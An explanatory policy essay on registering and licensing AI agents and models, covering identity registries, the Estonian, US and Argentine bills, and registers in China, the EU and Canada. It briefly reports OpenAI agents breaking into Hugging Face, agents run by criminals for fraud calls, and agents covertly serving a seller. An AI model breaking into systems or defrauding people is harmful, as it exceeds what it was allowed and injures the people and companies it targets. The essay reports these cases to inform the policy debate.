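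Checking a day's records would be much harder than storing them. At a thousand characters each, they would take up about 500 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. But a café owner with five agents would have 500 helpers a day, and to check them all herself she would have to confirm one about every three minutes, day and night. In practice, software would file the entries, and the register would contain whatever the software reported about itself. A helper that runs for 20 milliseconds would also finish before a registry on another continent could reply to a query about it.

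A register could instead list lineages, with one entry covering an agent and every copy or helper that descends from it, or it could list only principals.

| What the register lists | New records in the example | What the dealer could learn | What he would still have to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principals | 1 million, once | Who answers for the order | Which of her five agents placed it |
| Lineages | 5 million, once | Who answers, which agent the order came from and what it may do | Which copy or helper acted |
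| Instances | 500 million a day, after the first 5 million | All of the above, and which copy acted | Why it acted as it did |

A register of lineages seems the best trade-off for most purchases. Helpers would not need entries, because the registered agent could give each one a signed permission. The permission might let whoever holds a certain key ask for chair prices until five o'clock but not buy anything. A dealer would check the agent's signature on the permission and the helper's signature on the request. According to Hadfield and colleagues, existing and proposed standards already support narrow, revocable permissions of this kind.

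The provider would still have to keep a log of what each copy did, since the dealer and the café owner may disagree about which of them caused the mistake. That leaves the evidence with a company that may itself be at fault. A registry could reasonably require a separate entry for each copy in a few risky settings, such as opening bank accounts, where there would be far fewer copies to register.

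A register of principals is cheaper still, and answers the dealer's first question. Beyer (2026) raises the same concern in *Problem Statement for Human‑Anchored Agent Identity, Delegation, and Provenance*, arguing that existing identity systems can authenticate software but provide no model for tying it to the human who authorised it, especially once agents delegate work to other agents. Estonia's proposed code would also belong to the principal. But a register that lists only principals doesn't distinguish between a person's agents, so a dealer who blocked the café owner's faulty shopping agent might also block the one that pays her bills.

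Chan and colleagues use telephone scams to show what lineages could add. A criminal's agent creates many helpers, perhaps with several providers, to make fraudulent calls. The telephone company logs the helper's ID with each call. When victims complain, the police follow the links from the helpers to the first agent, and from there to the criminal. Chan and colleagues concede that the police might find the criminal without IDs by tracing internet addresses, in which case the IDs would only save time. The scheme also depends on the criminal using providers that issue IDs, or on the telephone company refusing calls without them.

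Mergers are harder, because a merged agent may have more than one principal. Suppose ten café owners combine their agents to negotiate a bulk discount, and the combined agent orders 120 chairs from a dealer. Chan and colleagues' rules would give it a new ID with links to all ten originals. The dealer could use the links to see where the agent came from, but not whether each owner owes him for 12 chairs or any one of them can be made to pay for all 120. A registry could avoid this dispute by requiring a merged agent to name one principal, or state how the owners share the debt, before it buys anything.

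### Tying the identity to a chip

Chan and colleagues' rules rely on the company that runs an agent for its users to issue the ID, so people who run agents on their own computers would have no one to issue them one. Websites that required an ID could lock these people out. Chan and colleagues suggest a free automatic service for them, like Let's Encrypt, which issues security certificates to websites. A different approach ties an agent's identity to the computer it runs on.

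*Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) sets out such a design in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. The draft is one person's proposal, and the task force has not endorsed it. Drake is affiliated with 1id.com, which the draft lists among its implementations, so he has an interest in the design's adoption. David Brin, a physicist and novelist, has made a related proposal that each AI have a registered "home" in a particular piece of hardware.

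Many computers contain a security chip with a secret key that is designed never to leave the chip, and the manufacturer can certify that the chip is genuine. To register at the highest level, an agent must prove that it can use such a chip. The registry then checks that nobody has registered the chip before. A security token, a small device that plugs into a computer, can be used instead. Each chip or token can support only one identity. A single worldwide registry keeps the list, because if there were two, the same chip could be used to register an identity in each.

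Drake mainly aims to counter Sybil attacks, in which one person poses as many. Someone who wants 10,000 fake customers to praise a product can create 10,000 software keys for almost nothing. If each identity needs a $30 security token, the same crowd costs $300,000. A registry that links agents to their principals can also resist this attack, because its records would show that all 10,000 identities belong to one person, but it has to collect names.

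The rule limits the number of identities but not the number of copies of an agent that can use one chip. One computer may run hundreds of copies that all sign through the same chip, so the signature cannot show which copy ordered the chairs. Nobody could give each of the 500 million daily helpers its own token either, so they would have to share their parent's identity or register at a lower level.

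The draft has weaker levels for agents without a suitable chip. The lowest requires only an ordinary software key, and a user can make any number of these. A higher level covers the virtual security chips that cloud companies provide and can create at will. The café owner's agent probably runs in a data centre beside thousands of others, so it would probably register at one of these levels. The strongest protection would go mostly to agents with their own machine or token.

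An identity in this system is permanent. Even after an agent has retired, the registry never deletes its identity, gives its identifier to another agent, or frees its chip for a new identity. This is meant to stop an agent with a bad reputation from wiping its record and starting again on the same machine. However, someone who buys a second-hand computer might be unable to register an agent with its chip because the chip is already tied to a stranger's agent.

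The record would be of little use to someone dealing with an agent. It holds the agent's identifier, registration date and hardware, and whether the agent is still operating. The draft bars the registry from adding the operator's contact details, and an agent does not need to have a human operator. Someone could use the record to confirm that they dealt with the same agent last month, which helps if it paid then, but they could not find out whom to sue.

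The registry also has no power to punish. In the April version of the draft, Drake called it "a birth certificate office, not a police department". The October version drops that comparison from its design principles but still says that nobody may revoke an identity. Websites and reputation services would decide for themselves whom to trust. Hadfield, by contrast, wants the authority to be able to cancel the registration of an agent that breaks the law.

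The two approaches could work together, because Drake lets other services attach claims to an identity, including who operates the agent. A bank or a public registry could issue a claim that names the café owner as principal, and could withdraw the claim if her agent misbehaved. The agent would keep its identity, but a dealer who required a valid claim would no longer sell to it.

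## What do the first bills on registering AI agents require?

A bill in Estonia would let people record in a register that a piece of software acts for them. In the United States, the AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner of Virginia introduced in July 2026, would require companies to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, before their agents could use the largest online platforms. A bill in Argentina would register companies run by AI agents, and each company would be a legal person.

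### Estonia's agent code

Estonia's plan was originally larger. In June 2026, Prime Minister Kristen Michal backed an advisory board's proposal to issue agents with "AI ID codes", according to the Government of Estonia's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026). An agent with a code could act for a person, a company or another organisation, but only within set limits. For example, its owner might let it only view data, or prepare payments below a certain sum. Michal wanted people to be able to use an assistant for one job without giving it access to all their data and services.

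The draft law that followed in October covered less. It would link an "agent code" to a person in a shared register, Daily Baltic reports. The government had first planned to let both companies and individuals register agents, and to let each person register several. It limited the first stage to one agent per individual so that it could assess how the system worked before considering more. The café owner could register an agent in her own name, but not in the name of a company that owned the café. If she had already registered an agent to review her bank balance, she could not register her shopping agent too.

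Limiting each person to one registered agent lets the code identify the agent as well as the person, though not which copy of the agent acted.

The government also changed its account of what a code is. Biometric Update's *Estonia’s AI agent ID plan raises new questions about digital identity* took the June announcement to mean that an agent in Estonia now had an identity. In October Liina Vahtras, the minister for the economy and industry, said that a code would not give an agent its own identity. She said the code was meant to help people distinguish themselves from machines acting in their name.

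This matters because every Estonian resident already has a personal identification code, and its holder can own property, sign contracts and owe tax. If an agent had an equivalent code, people would soon ask whether it could do these things too. According to the minister, the agent code is a second number for the same person. An airline that received it would know that software had picked the seat, but its customer would still be the person.

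The sharpest criticism came from Cybernetica, an IT company that helped design Estonia's digital government. In 11 pages of comments, it called the draft incomplete and contradictory and warned that it could be dangerous if adopted as written. No ministry had approved the draft by the deadline, and the only government body that had was the State Chancellery.

Arne Ansper, a development manager at Cybernetica, argued that registration alone would not make an agent secure. Estonians use an ID card or one of two phone-based systems, Mobile-ID and Smart-ID, to prove who they are online and to sign documents. Ansper said an agent would need about as strong a way to prove its identity and sign. If its method were weaker and its user gave it broad authority, the scheme could lower overall security.

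For example, if the café owner lets her agent make payments, and the agent identifies itself to her bank with a password stored on a server, a thief could empty her account with just that password, instead of needing her card and its PIN. The bank might even be less suspicious of the thief's requests, because they would come with a code from a state register.

Vahtras's reply about identity doesn't answer this. Even if the code only labels a person's actions, the bank has to check that the person's agent sent the request. The spending limits in the June plan would reduce what a thief could take, but Daily Baltic does not mention them in its account of the October draft.

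A separate state project may provide a better answer. The Estonian Information System Authority's *Reason Reserve / Aruait* describes a €1 million programme on how a public service can verify whom an agent represents and what it may do. The project treats permission to look up information, permission to act and permission to sign as separate. An agent could therefore fetch the café's records for a permit application but still have to ask the owner to sign it. The project will test this on one service and runs until April 2028. If the agent code comes into use much earlier, people could be registering agents before public services have a common way to check them.

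The cabinet approved the bill on 12 November, less than three weeks after Cybernetica's criticism became public. According to Teige, it amends the Public Information Act. The Riigikogu, Estonia's parliament, has to pass the bill before anyone can register a code.

### Warner's right of entry

Warner's bill is as much about competition as about safety. A large online shop can favour its own assistant and shut out a rival's, or offer customers an assistant that covertly serves the shop's interests. The bill would give users the right to use an agent of their choice, which it calls a "custodial user agent". In *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, Ellen Goodman (2026) traces the idea to a 1968 decision by US regulators that made the telephone monopoly let customers attach other companies' equipment to its network.

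The right applies to consumer platforms with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in any month of the past year, in fields such as shopping, social media and personal finance. Each platform would have to maintain an interface that lets an agent do what its user can do, on the same terms. The furniture dealer's own website would fall far below the threshold, but a marketplace where he sells chairs might exceed it.

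The firm that offers the café owner's shopping agent would have to register to get in. The U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), the discussion draft that Warner released in June, would require the provider to register, not each agent or running copy. The FTC could let the firm register by self-attestation, meaning the firm itself declares that it meets the terms. The FTC or an outside certifier would then have 180 days to evaluate the registration.

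The draft does not settle whether the agent may work in the meantime. It requires registration before access but not a finished evaluation, so the firm could probably start at once. That fits badly with the purpose of registration, which the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* describes as keeping out malicious apps that pose as helpful ones. Its example is "This Is Your Digital Life", the quiz app through which the consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. A dishonest firm could falsely attest to its honesty and have access to its customers' accounts for nearly six months. The register would be more useful afterwards, because the FTC could strike the firm off and every large platform could then refuse its agents.

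The FTC could recognise independent certifiers, which would publish standards and periodically assess providers against them. A provider with a certificate in good standing would be presumed to be meeting its duties, and an accuser would need evidence to rebut this. A certifier could not belong to an agent provider or large platform, or get most of its income from one. However, a certifier paid equally by ten clients would meet the income limit and still have a reason to keep them happy.

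Users could not sign away the duties that an agent owes them. Under the June draft, an agent must:

- protect the user's data and not use it for advertising or sell it;
- avoid benefiting itself at the user's expense, or causing her harm that it could reasonably foresee;
- follow her directions and reasonable expectations, with the care of an ordinarily prudent person;
- keep real-time records of what it does and show them to her on request;
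- get her express permission before passing its authority to an agent that another company operates.

If the agent ordered 120 chairs when the café owner asked for 12, it would break the duty to follow her directions. She could ask for the records and complain to the FTC. The FTC could fine the firm, counting each affected customer as a separate violation, or deregister it. For a firm whose product is a shopping agent, deregistration would probably be worse than most fines.

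The dealer would get much less, because the agent has to show its records to its user but not to the people it deals with. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill does not settle when an agent's action legally binds its user, or who bears the loss when an agent with valid credentials exceeds its instructions. The June draft leaves this problem to a working group of federal agencies, which would develop proposals to prevent harm to businesses from agents' fraud, misuse or "genuine mistake".

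Platforms could refuse an agent whose provider had not registered, one that repeatedly helped with fraud, or one whose user had withdrawn consent. They could also set security standards and refuse agents that failed them. Because a platform may be refusing a competitor, it would have to explain each refusal under these standards to the provider and report it to the FTC, which would publish the report without private details. The provider would have 14 days (provisional in the draft) to fix the fault and could appeal to the FTC. A platform could also charge for heavy use, such as an agent checking one price thousands of times an hour.

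Goodman doubts that anyone can yet do the checking the bill assumes. A log can show that an agent ordered 120 chairs, but investigators also need to know why, since the agent may have made a mistake or been serving the seller. She notes that models' explanations of their own reasoning are not reliable enough for this, and that when several agents interact, nobody may be able to trace a bad result to one of them. She thinks Congress could still advance auditing methods by requiring them, if the institutions are strong enough.

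Goodman also worries about the commission that would keep the register. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the US Supreme Court upheld the president's power to fire the commissioners of independent agencies such as the FTC. She singles out registration as a part of the bill that may rely too much on the commission's independence. An administration that disliked a provider could press the commission to strike it off, and the provider would then lose its right to enter every large platform at once. This would be harder to undo than a fine, because customers who had moved to a rival might not come back even if a court later overturned the decision.

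The June draft also counts people who run their own agents as providers. A café owner who ran a free AI agent on her laptop would have to register with the FTC before the agent could use a large platform's interface, and she would then owe the statutory duties to herself. If such agents became common, the FTC could receive far more filings than if only companies had to register.

She might avoid this by letting the agent control her web browser and visit the platform as if it were her. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill doesn't address such agents, which are part of the wider problem of unregistered agents.

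Warner introduced the bill on 21 July, the day OpenAI reported that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and cited the incident to support his proposals. An investigation by METR, a group that tests AI systems, found that about 700 agents had carried out the attack. The bill's registration rule would probably not have covered any of them, because they were not acting for a consumer and did not get in through an interface that Hugging Face had offered them.

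The bill, S. 5051, went to the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. Unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and Warner will have to introduce it again.

### A record or a condition of access

Estonia's bill records a delegation, meaning that one party has authorised another to act for it. Warner's bill makes registration the price of access.

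| | Estonia's bill | AI AGENT Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who registers | An individual, for one agent at first | The company that offers the agent, or a user who runs her own |
| What the entry establishes | That software acts for this person | That the provider has accepted duties to its users |
| What an unregistered agent goes without | An official link to its principal | The right to use platforms with more than 50 million US customers |
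| Who could trace the café owner | The authorities, through the register | The platform, through her account with it |

The difference affects who will register. A company that sells shopping agents would have a strong commercial reason to join Warner's register, because its product would be worth little if it couldn't enter the largest shops. An Estonian would gain from an agent code only if banks, shops and public offices started asking for it. Until they do, the register would mostly contain agents that cause little trouble, because careful people might register but fraudsters would not.

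A mistake by the authority does more harm under Warner's approach. If Estonia wrongly deleted a code, the owner could presumably still use her agent wherever services didn't ask for a code. If the FTC wrongly deregistered a provider, all of its customers could lose their agents on the large platforms, where registration would in effect be a licence. New York's daily penalty for frontier developers that fail to file has no comparable effect.

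### Registering the company itself

Neither bill makes an agent a legal person, which is an entity that can own property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. Registering a company does create a legal person, so the company can owe money that its founders don't personally owe.

President Javier Milei of Argentina sent the Senate a draft law on businesses that AI operates in May 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* (2026). Under the bill, a "non-human corporation" run by agents or robots could sign contracts and hold assets, and it would not need human shareholders. The Senate was considering the bill in June, according to iProfesional's *Habilitarían empresas manejadas por inteligencia artificial y sin empleados* (2026), and it was still a bill in late September.

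Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* that even the most autonomous kind of company would need a human legal representative for any act that requires a person's signature. It would also need a human promoter, who would set the company up and have unlimited liability for its obligations at formation. According to Fossaceca in *Algocracia y DAO*, the administrator would be liable for harm from deliberate wrongdoing, abuse of powers, or breaches of the law, the company's statutes or its instructions.

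Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, has long required by statute that every corporate director be a natural person. Anyone who wants AI-run corporations there has to get that rule changed or keep at least one human on the board.

Some people see any register of agents as a step towards making them legal persons. The European Parliament's 2017 resolution on robots called for a register and also asked the European Commission to consider whether the most sophisticated robots could become "electronic persons" responsible for damage they caused. The two ideas overlap, since a court can't hold an agent to a debt unless it can identify that agent. But a register that names a principal also weakens the case for personhood, because it gives an injured party a human being or a company to sue. Slides from a workshop at the ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency, present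 legal capacity for agents and clear accountability for existing persons as alternatives, and call the first impractical and at the very least premature. Estonia's agent code takes the second approach.

Critics of the Argentine bill fear that owners will use AI-run companies to escape liability. Experts who spoke to the news agency EFE said the bill would turn Argentina into a "laboratory of artificial impunity", according to ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026). "Impunity" is too strong, because the promoter and the administrator can be held liable, though their liability has gaps.

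Suppose the café owner sets up an AI-run company, puts $1,000 into it and lets it buy her furniture. In its second year, the company orders 120 chairs at $80 each from a dealer, who delivers them. The dealer knows who owes him $9,600, because the company is in the register, but the company has only $1,000. As promoter, the café owner has unlimited liability for obligations at formation, but that probably doesn't cover an order placed a year later. The administrator could say that the software made an honest mistake and that no human broke any rule. Unless the dealer can get his chairs back, he loses $8,600.

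Ordinary companies can leave creditors in the same position. In *Salomon v Salomon* (1897), the British case that settled the principle, the House of Lords held that a bootmaker who owned nearly all the shares in his company did not have to pay its debts when it failed. But managers of an ordinary company usually risk their jobs and reputations if it cheats its suppliers. Software doesn't face those risks, and one person could use it to run hundreds of companies with almost no assets.

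A separate bill in Argentina's Chamber of Deputies, the *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana* ("Regime of Corporate Modernization, Agile Jurisdiction and Human Responsibility"), would also allow automated companies. It would let founders register a company within 24 hours, but it includes rules to identify a company's real owners. Those rules would help the dealer find out that one café owner was behind a string of insolvent furniture buyers, though he would still need a legal ground for making her pay.

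## What have existing registers of AI systems achieved?

None of those bills is in force yet, but several governments already register AI systems. China has done so since 2022 and Canada since November 2025, and the European Union has passed rules for a database. It is much easier to find out how many entries these registers hold than whether registration has protected anyone.

### China's filing system

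China's first filing rule took effect in March 2022. It covers algorithms that choose what people see online, including news feeds, short videos, search rankings and shopping recommendations, as 解, 任 and 周 (2026) explain in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, a law firm's survey of China's AI rules. A company must file its algorithm if the service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities", which roughly means it could influence what many people think or do. In January 2023 the government extended the duty to software that generates text, voices, images or virtual people. Both the companies that supply this technology and those that offer it to the public must file.

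A company must file within ten working days of launch, giving its name, the type of service and algorithm, and the field of use. Guangzhou Municipal Government's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for local firms, lists four documents to attach: a signed undertaking, an account of how the company meets its safety responsibilities, its own assessment of the algorithm's safety, and the text proposed for publication. This looks like ordinary registration, since the company is already operating and assesses its own algorithm.

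China has a stricter procedure for generative AI. Under measures adopted in 2023, a provider whose service could influence public opinion must also carry out a security assessment and file the service itself. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, call this "dual filing" because the provider files the algorithm with the national regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, and the generative service with the regulator's provincial office. The provincial office forwards the service filing to the national regulator, which publishes a number for each successfully filed model. A company that builds on someone else's filed model only has to register its product locally. In the café owner's case, the laboratory would file its model, and the firm that sells the shopping agent would at most have to register its product.

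| End of | Services filed nationally | Products registered locally |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 | Not given |
| December 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| February 2026 | 796 | 481 |
| April 2026 | 868 | 530 |

All these counts originally came from the regulator. Cui (2025) reported the national filings for 2023 and 2024, and the figures for 2025 come from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The April totals add the 72 filings and 49 registrations in Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) to the February totals.

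China's filing procedure for generative models works much more like asking permission, although the Chinese word for filing, *bei'an*, normally means putting something on record. The Guangzhou guide describes the procedure as a filing for going online. It also takes longer than putting a form on record would. By February 2026 Beijing had completed filings for 216 models and had cut the average time to two months, partly by giving companies one-to-one guidance, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026).

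Apple launched its AI phone features in the United States in October 2024 but completed its Chinese filing only in July 2026, along with six other phone makers' services, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest from the law firm Merits & Tree. Apple may have had other reasons for the delay. The regulator announces only successful filings, so its lists don't show how many it rejected or how many companies gave up.

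Filing also matters because others check for it. A live product must display its model's name and its filing or registration number, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information* (2026). Huawei has added a filing check to its app store, so an app without a number may not reach Huawei's customers.

In April 2026 the Chinese regulator began a campaign against AI abuses, including failure to file. By early July officials had acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps and agents, according to MLex's *China removes 14,000 illegal AI products in nationwide cleanup* (2026). That is about ten times the number of services that had filed or registered by the end of April. MLex's *Chinese Internet regulator cracks down on AI-technology misuse in new initiative* reports that the first phase of another campaign against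 AI misuse dealt with some 3,500 products.

The takedown figures show that a state can remove unapproved products in large numbers when app stores and local offices help, but not how much harm the filing system prevented. The campaign also targeted weak content filters, poisoned training data and missing labels on AI-generated material, and the regulator's summary did not break down the 14,000 products by fault. Some may have been harmless services whose owners had not filed. Because filing depends on a service's influence over public opinion, some of what the regulator counts as success may be the suppression of lawful criticism, which many people outside China would call a harm.

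### The EU's database

Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system and any public body that uses it must each make an entry in the EU's database. Entries about policing, migration and border control go into a section that the public can't read.

The most contested entries are for products that belong to a listed field such as hiring but that their providers consider not high-risk, for example because they perform only a narrow procedural task. Under the original Act, the provider still had to register such a product and summarise its reasons. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to drop this duty (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission announced Proposal for Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*, 2025). That would have hidden the cases a regulator has most reason to check, because a provider that wrongly exempted its own product would not have appeared in the database.

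The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, both put the duty back, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), keeps the duty, but the form no longer includes the list of member states where the product is available or the short summary of why the provider thinks the product is not high-risk.

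The provider must still name the exception it relies on. It must also write up its assessment before the product goes on the market, and national authorities can ask to see that assessment. A rejected job applicant could therefore learn from the database that the maker of the sorting software had claimed the exception for narrow tasks, but not why it thought the task was narrow. The missing explanation makes the entry less useful to outsiders, but matters little to a regulator with the time to request the assessment.

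The same regulation postponed the rules that define a high-risk system and set out its provider's main duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, 16 months later than planned, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The regulation did not postpone the part of the Act that contains the article on registration, so that article has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But only the postponed rules define the systems that must be registered, so the duty will probably have little practical effect before December 2027.

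Even then, the database will miss many systems that are already in use. The Act exempts a high-risk system that was on the market before December 2027 unless its design later changes significantly. If a provider sold one unit before that date, later units of the same type and model are also exempt. Companies therefore have a reason to release products before the deadline and avoid significant design changes afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities lose the exemption on 2 August 2030. Because its main rules do not yet apply, the database has had little chance to prevent or remedy harm.

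### Canada's federal register

Canada's register covers only the federal government's systems. The government published it to meet a commitment to transparency, and said it would also help departments avoid duplicating each other's work. Each entry has fields for the system's name, description, developer, main users, status, capabilities, data sources and results, and for whether it uses the government's banks of personal information.

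Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, analysed all 409 entries, using a copy from December 2025. They first counted the answers in the fields with fixed categories and marked blanks as "unspecified". They then read the descriptions and coded them under a framework for algorithms in government, which has three parts:

- the algorithm, including its data, the kind of help it gives and how uncertain its results are;
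- the bureaucracy around it, including resources, training and law;
- the discretion of the people who use it, including their expertise, values and rules of thumb.

They coded both what each entry contained and what it left out. The first author did the initial coding, and the four authors settled disagreements by discussion. They did not measure how often separate coders would agree, and they give no counts for most omissions. Their figures from the fixed fields are therefore more reliable than their findings that entries "rarely" mention something.

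According to the fixed fields, about 86 per cent of the systems, such as chatbots that search internal documents, are for government employees. About 44 per cent were in development and 39 per cent were in use. Departments had built 43 per cent themselves and obtained 38 per cent from outside suppliers, and Microsoft supplied 46 systems. About 21 per cent use personal information. The entries for another 24 per cent, roughly 100 systems, do not specify the data used, and many other entries give only a phrase such as "internal documents".

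Only 42 of the federal government's more than 200 departments and agencies appear in the register. Readers can't tell whether the others use no AI or haven't reported it. Requiring every department and agency to file, even if only to report that it uses none, would settle the question with little effort.

The most serious gaps concern what people do with a system's output. The border agency uses a tool called SSAName3, or Fuzzy Search, to flag high-risk travellers and goods. It draws on 28 banks of personal information, more than any other system in the register, but the entry explains almost nothing about how officers review a flag. A traveller whom officers pull aside can't learn from the entry whether they had to act on the flag or could have dismissed it. Das and colleagues found that entries for tools used in medical assessments or security screening seldom explain how staff are trained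 to recognise a wrong result.

Some entries show uncertainty more clearly. Several legal research tools are listed as pilots, and their output is still being compared with lawyers' usual methods. Other entries make difficult work look routine. One system uses image recognition to check the identity documents of people who apply for a social insurance number. Its entry says this happens "when certain criteria are met" but does not discuss poor images or new kinds of fraud.

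A register's contents also depend on what its keepers count as AI. Das and colleagues looked for Chinook, a tool that immigration officers use to process applications for visas, study permits and work permits, but didn't find it under that name. Immigration lawyers worry that the tool leads to unfair refusals. The immigration department has long maintained that Chinook doesn't use AI, so the omission may come from the definition rather than a wish to hide the tool. Either way, applicants who suspect that software influenced a refusal won't find Chinook listed by name.

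A federal body that automates decisions must also complete and publish an assessment of how the system could affect people's rights. Few entries in the register mention a completed assessment. Das and colleagues cite a separate count, which found published assessments for only 4 per cent of 303 automated tools, or about 12. Some of the 303 may not have needed one. Adding a field to the register for whether an assessment was due, and a link to the result, would show which systems needed one.

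Das and colleagues did not investigate whether anyone had used the register to challenge a decision or stop a faulty system, and a month after publication there would have been little to find. They warn that the register may offer visibility without giving people any means to contest a decision, which is a reasonable inference from what the entries lack. They also expect other countries' registers to have the same gaps, but a study of one register can't establish this.

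There is just as little evidence that the register has achieved the government's own aim. Several departments have adopted or adapted CANChat, a chatbot from the broadcasting and telecommunications regulator. This is the kind of sharing the register should encourage, but the departments were already using CANChat when the register came out.

### Amsterdam, Helsinki and the United Kingdom

Amsterdam and Helsinki opened public registers of algorithms in 2020, which Das and colleagues count among the earliest. Amsterdam's first entries included software that helped inspectors decide which reports of illegal holiday lets to investigate. Both cities began with a few systems they chose themselves. An auditor could not calculate how complete such a register is without a separate list of every system the city uses, and a city that had such a list could publish it as the register.

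In 2024 the UK government made it compulsory, through policy rather than statute, for central departments to publish a record of each significant algorithmic tool. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee reported that only 33 records were public by January 2025. That is a low number for a whole central government, and it suggests that a duty without a penalty produces few entries. But even a complete set of records would not show whether anyone had read one and used it to get a decision changed.

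### What makes an entry useful

A Chinese filing number affects what companies do, even though it contains almost no information, because an app store may ask for it. An entry in Canada's register contains much more information but has less effect, because nobody has to look at it before using the system.

Hadfield would require buyers to verify a model's registration, which would make this kind of check compulsory. The buyer's software might even repeat the check each time it sent the model a request, so officials could quickly stop a dangerous model's use by suspending its registration. A register entry can be very short for this purpose, as long as it is current and hard to fake.

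People affected by a system need different information. The traveller would want to know whether a match from SSAName3 obliges an officer to act, how often matches are wrong, and where to send a correction. The border agency probably knows most of this or could collect it, and could publish it without describing how the software works. Smugglers could exploit the matching rules, so the agency has a good reason to keep those secret, but that doesn't justify withholding an address for complaints.

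An error rate would also give auditors something to test. The Canadian entry for ProteBee, a generative AI tool for analysts, states a similarly testable aim of cutting processing time by at least 50 per cent. An auditor could time the work before and after the tool was introduced. Many other entries list only "improving efficiency" as the aim, which is too vague for anyone to show that the system has failed.

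## Should the most capable models need a licence before release?

If officials learn from a register that a new model could help someone spread a disease, they can ask its developer more questions, but they need another law to stop the release. Under a licensing law, the developer can't release the model until an authority approves it. Senator Adam Schiff of California introduced a bill of this kind, the MONITOR Act, on 3 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. Other proposals would let a developer release a model unless the government intervened.

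### What a licensing rule has to specify

Suppose the laboratory behind the café owner's shopping agent has trained a more capable model and wants to release it. It first has to know whether the law covers the model. The law therefore has to define which models count, using a measure such as New York's 10^26 operations, and specify whether a developer needs permission to train such a model, use it inside the company or release it. A rule that applied only at release would not have covered the internal OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face.

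The laboratory then has to supply evidence. It might compare how well untrained people carry out the steps for growing a dangerous virus with the model's help and with only a search engine. The examiner may also want a copy of the model without its usual refusals, because tests on the public version mostly show how well the safeguards work, and a determined user may get round them.

The examiner can be a public agency or a private firm. An agency may have too few specialists, while a private firm often gets its fee from the company it examines.

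The standard is the hardest part to write. Suppose 5 per cent of novices complete a laboratory task with a search engine and 15 per cent complete it with the model. Whoever writes a standard based on outcomes has to decide whether tripling the success rate is too much. A standard based on procedure only requires the developer to run the test and respond to the result. Compliance is easier to check, but a dangerous model could pass.

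The model will also change after approval, as the laboratory retrains it and customers connect it to new tools. If every change needed a fresh licence and each review took two months, as filing a model does in Beijing, a laboratory that updated its model monthly would always have about two versions awaiting approval. If no change needed one, the model in use might soon have little in common with the one the examiner saw. A licensing scheme could use the 20 per cent rule that McKernon and colleagues proposed for their register.

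Finally, the authority must be able to withdraw a licence. Withdrawing it achieves little once people have downloaded the model's weights. Even with a closed model, officials may hesitate if hospitals and banks depend on it.

A pre-release review can lose its force if developers may release a model when the agency misses its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework that would make developers submit each model to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's testing centre, before release. CAISI couldn't block a model, and a developer could release it if CAISI missed the deadline. The institute concludes that the requirement would constrain developers only to the extent that CAISI had the capacity to evaluate their models. If CAISI could evaluate ten models a year and developers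 submitted 25, the other 15 would go out without a finished evaluation. Under a licence those 15 would have to wait, so a slow agency would hurt developers and their customers instead of the public. The companies would have a strong reason to lobby for a bigger agency or a weaker law.

### From Altman's testimony to Mythos

OpenAI, which would have needed a licence, first put the idea before Congress. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability and be able to take licences away. He also proposed safety standards, including tests for abilities such as self-copying, and audits by outside experts.

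Two months later, Markus Anderljung published *Frontier AI Regulation* with co-authors who included Hadfield and employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They proposed a process for setting safety standards, a way to enforce them, and registration and reporting requirements so that officials could see what companies were building. They thought a regulator with power to fine developers might be enough to enforce the standards. If it wasn't, the government could require a licence to deploy a frontier model, and perhaps to develop one. They wanted to reserve licences for the riskiest activities, and warned that the industry might capture the regulator.

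Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley went further that September in their *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*, which proposed that an independent body license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4. To keep a licence, a developer would have to manage risks, test models before release, control its data and report incidents.

Congress passed none of this, and Altman changed his position. In May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI. Under Hawley and Blumenthal's later AI Risk Evaluation Act, Congress would receive a recommendation on federal oversight within 360 days, with permanent licensing as one option, according to MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, campaigns against building superhuman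 AI.) Meanwhile, California, New York and Illinois passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

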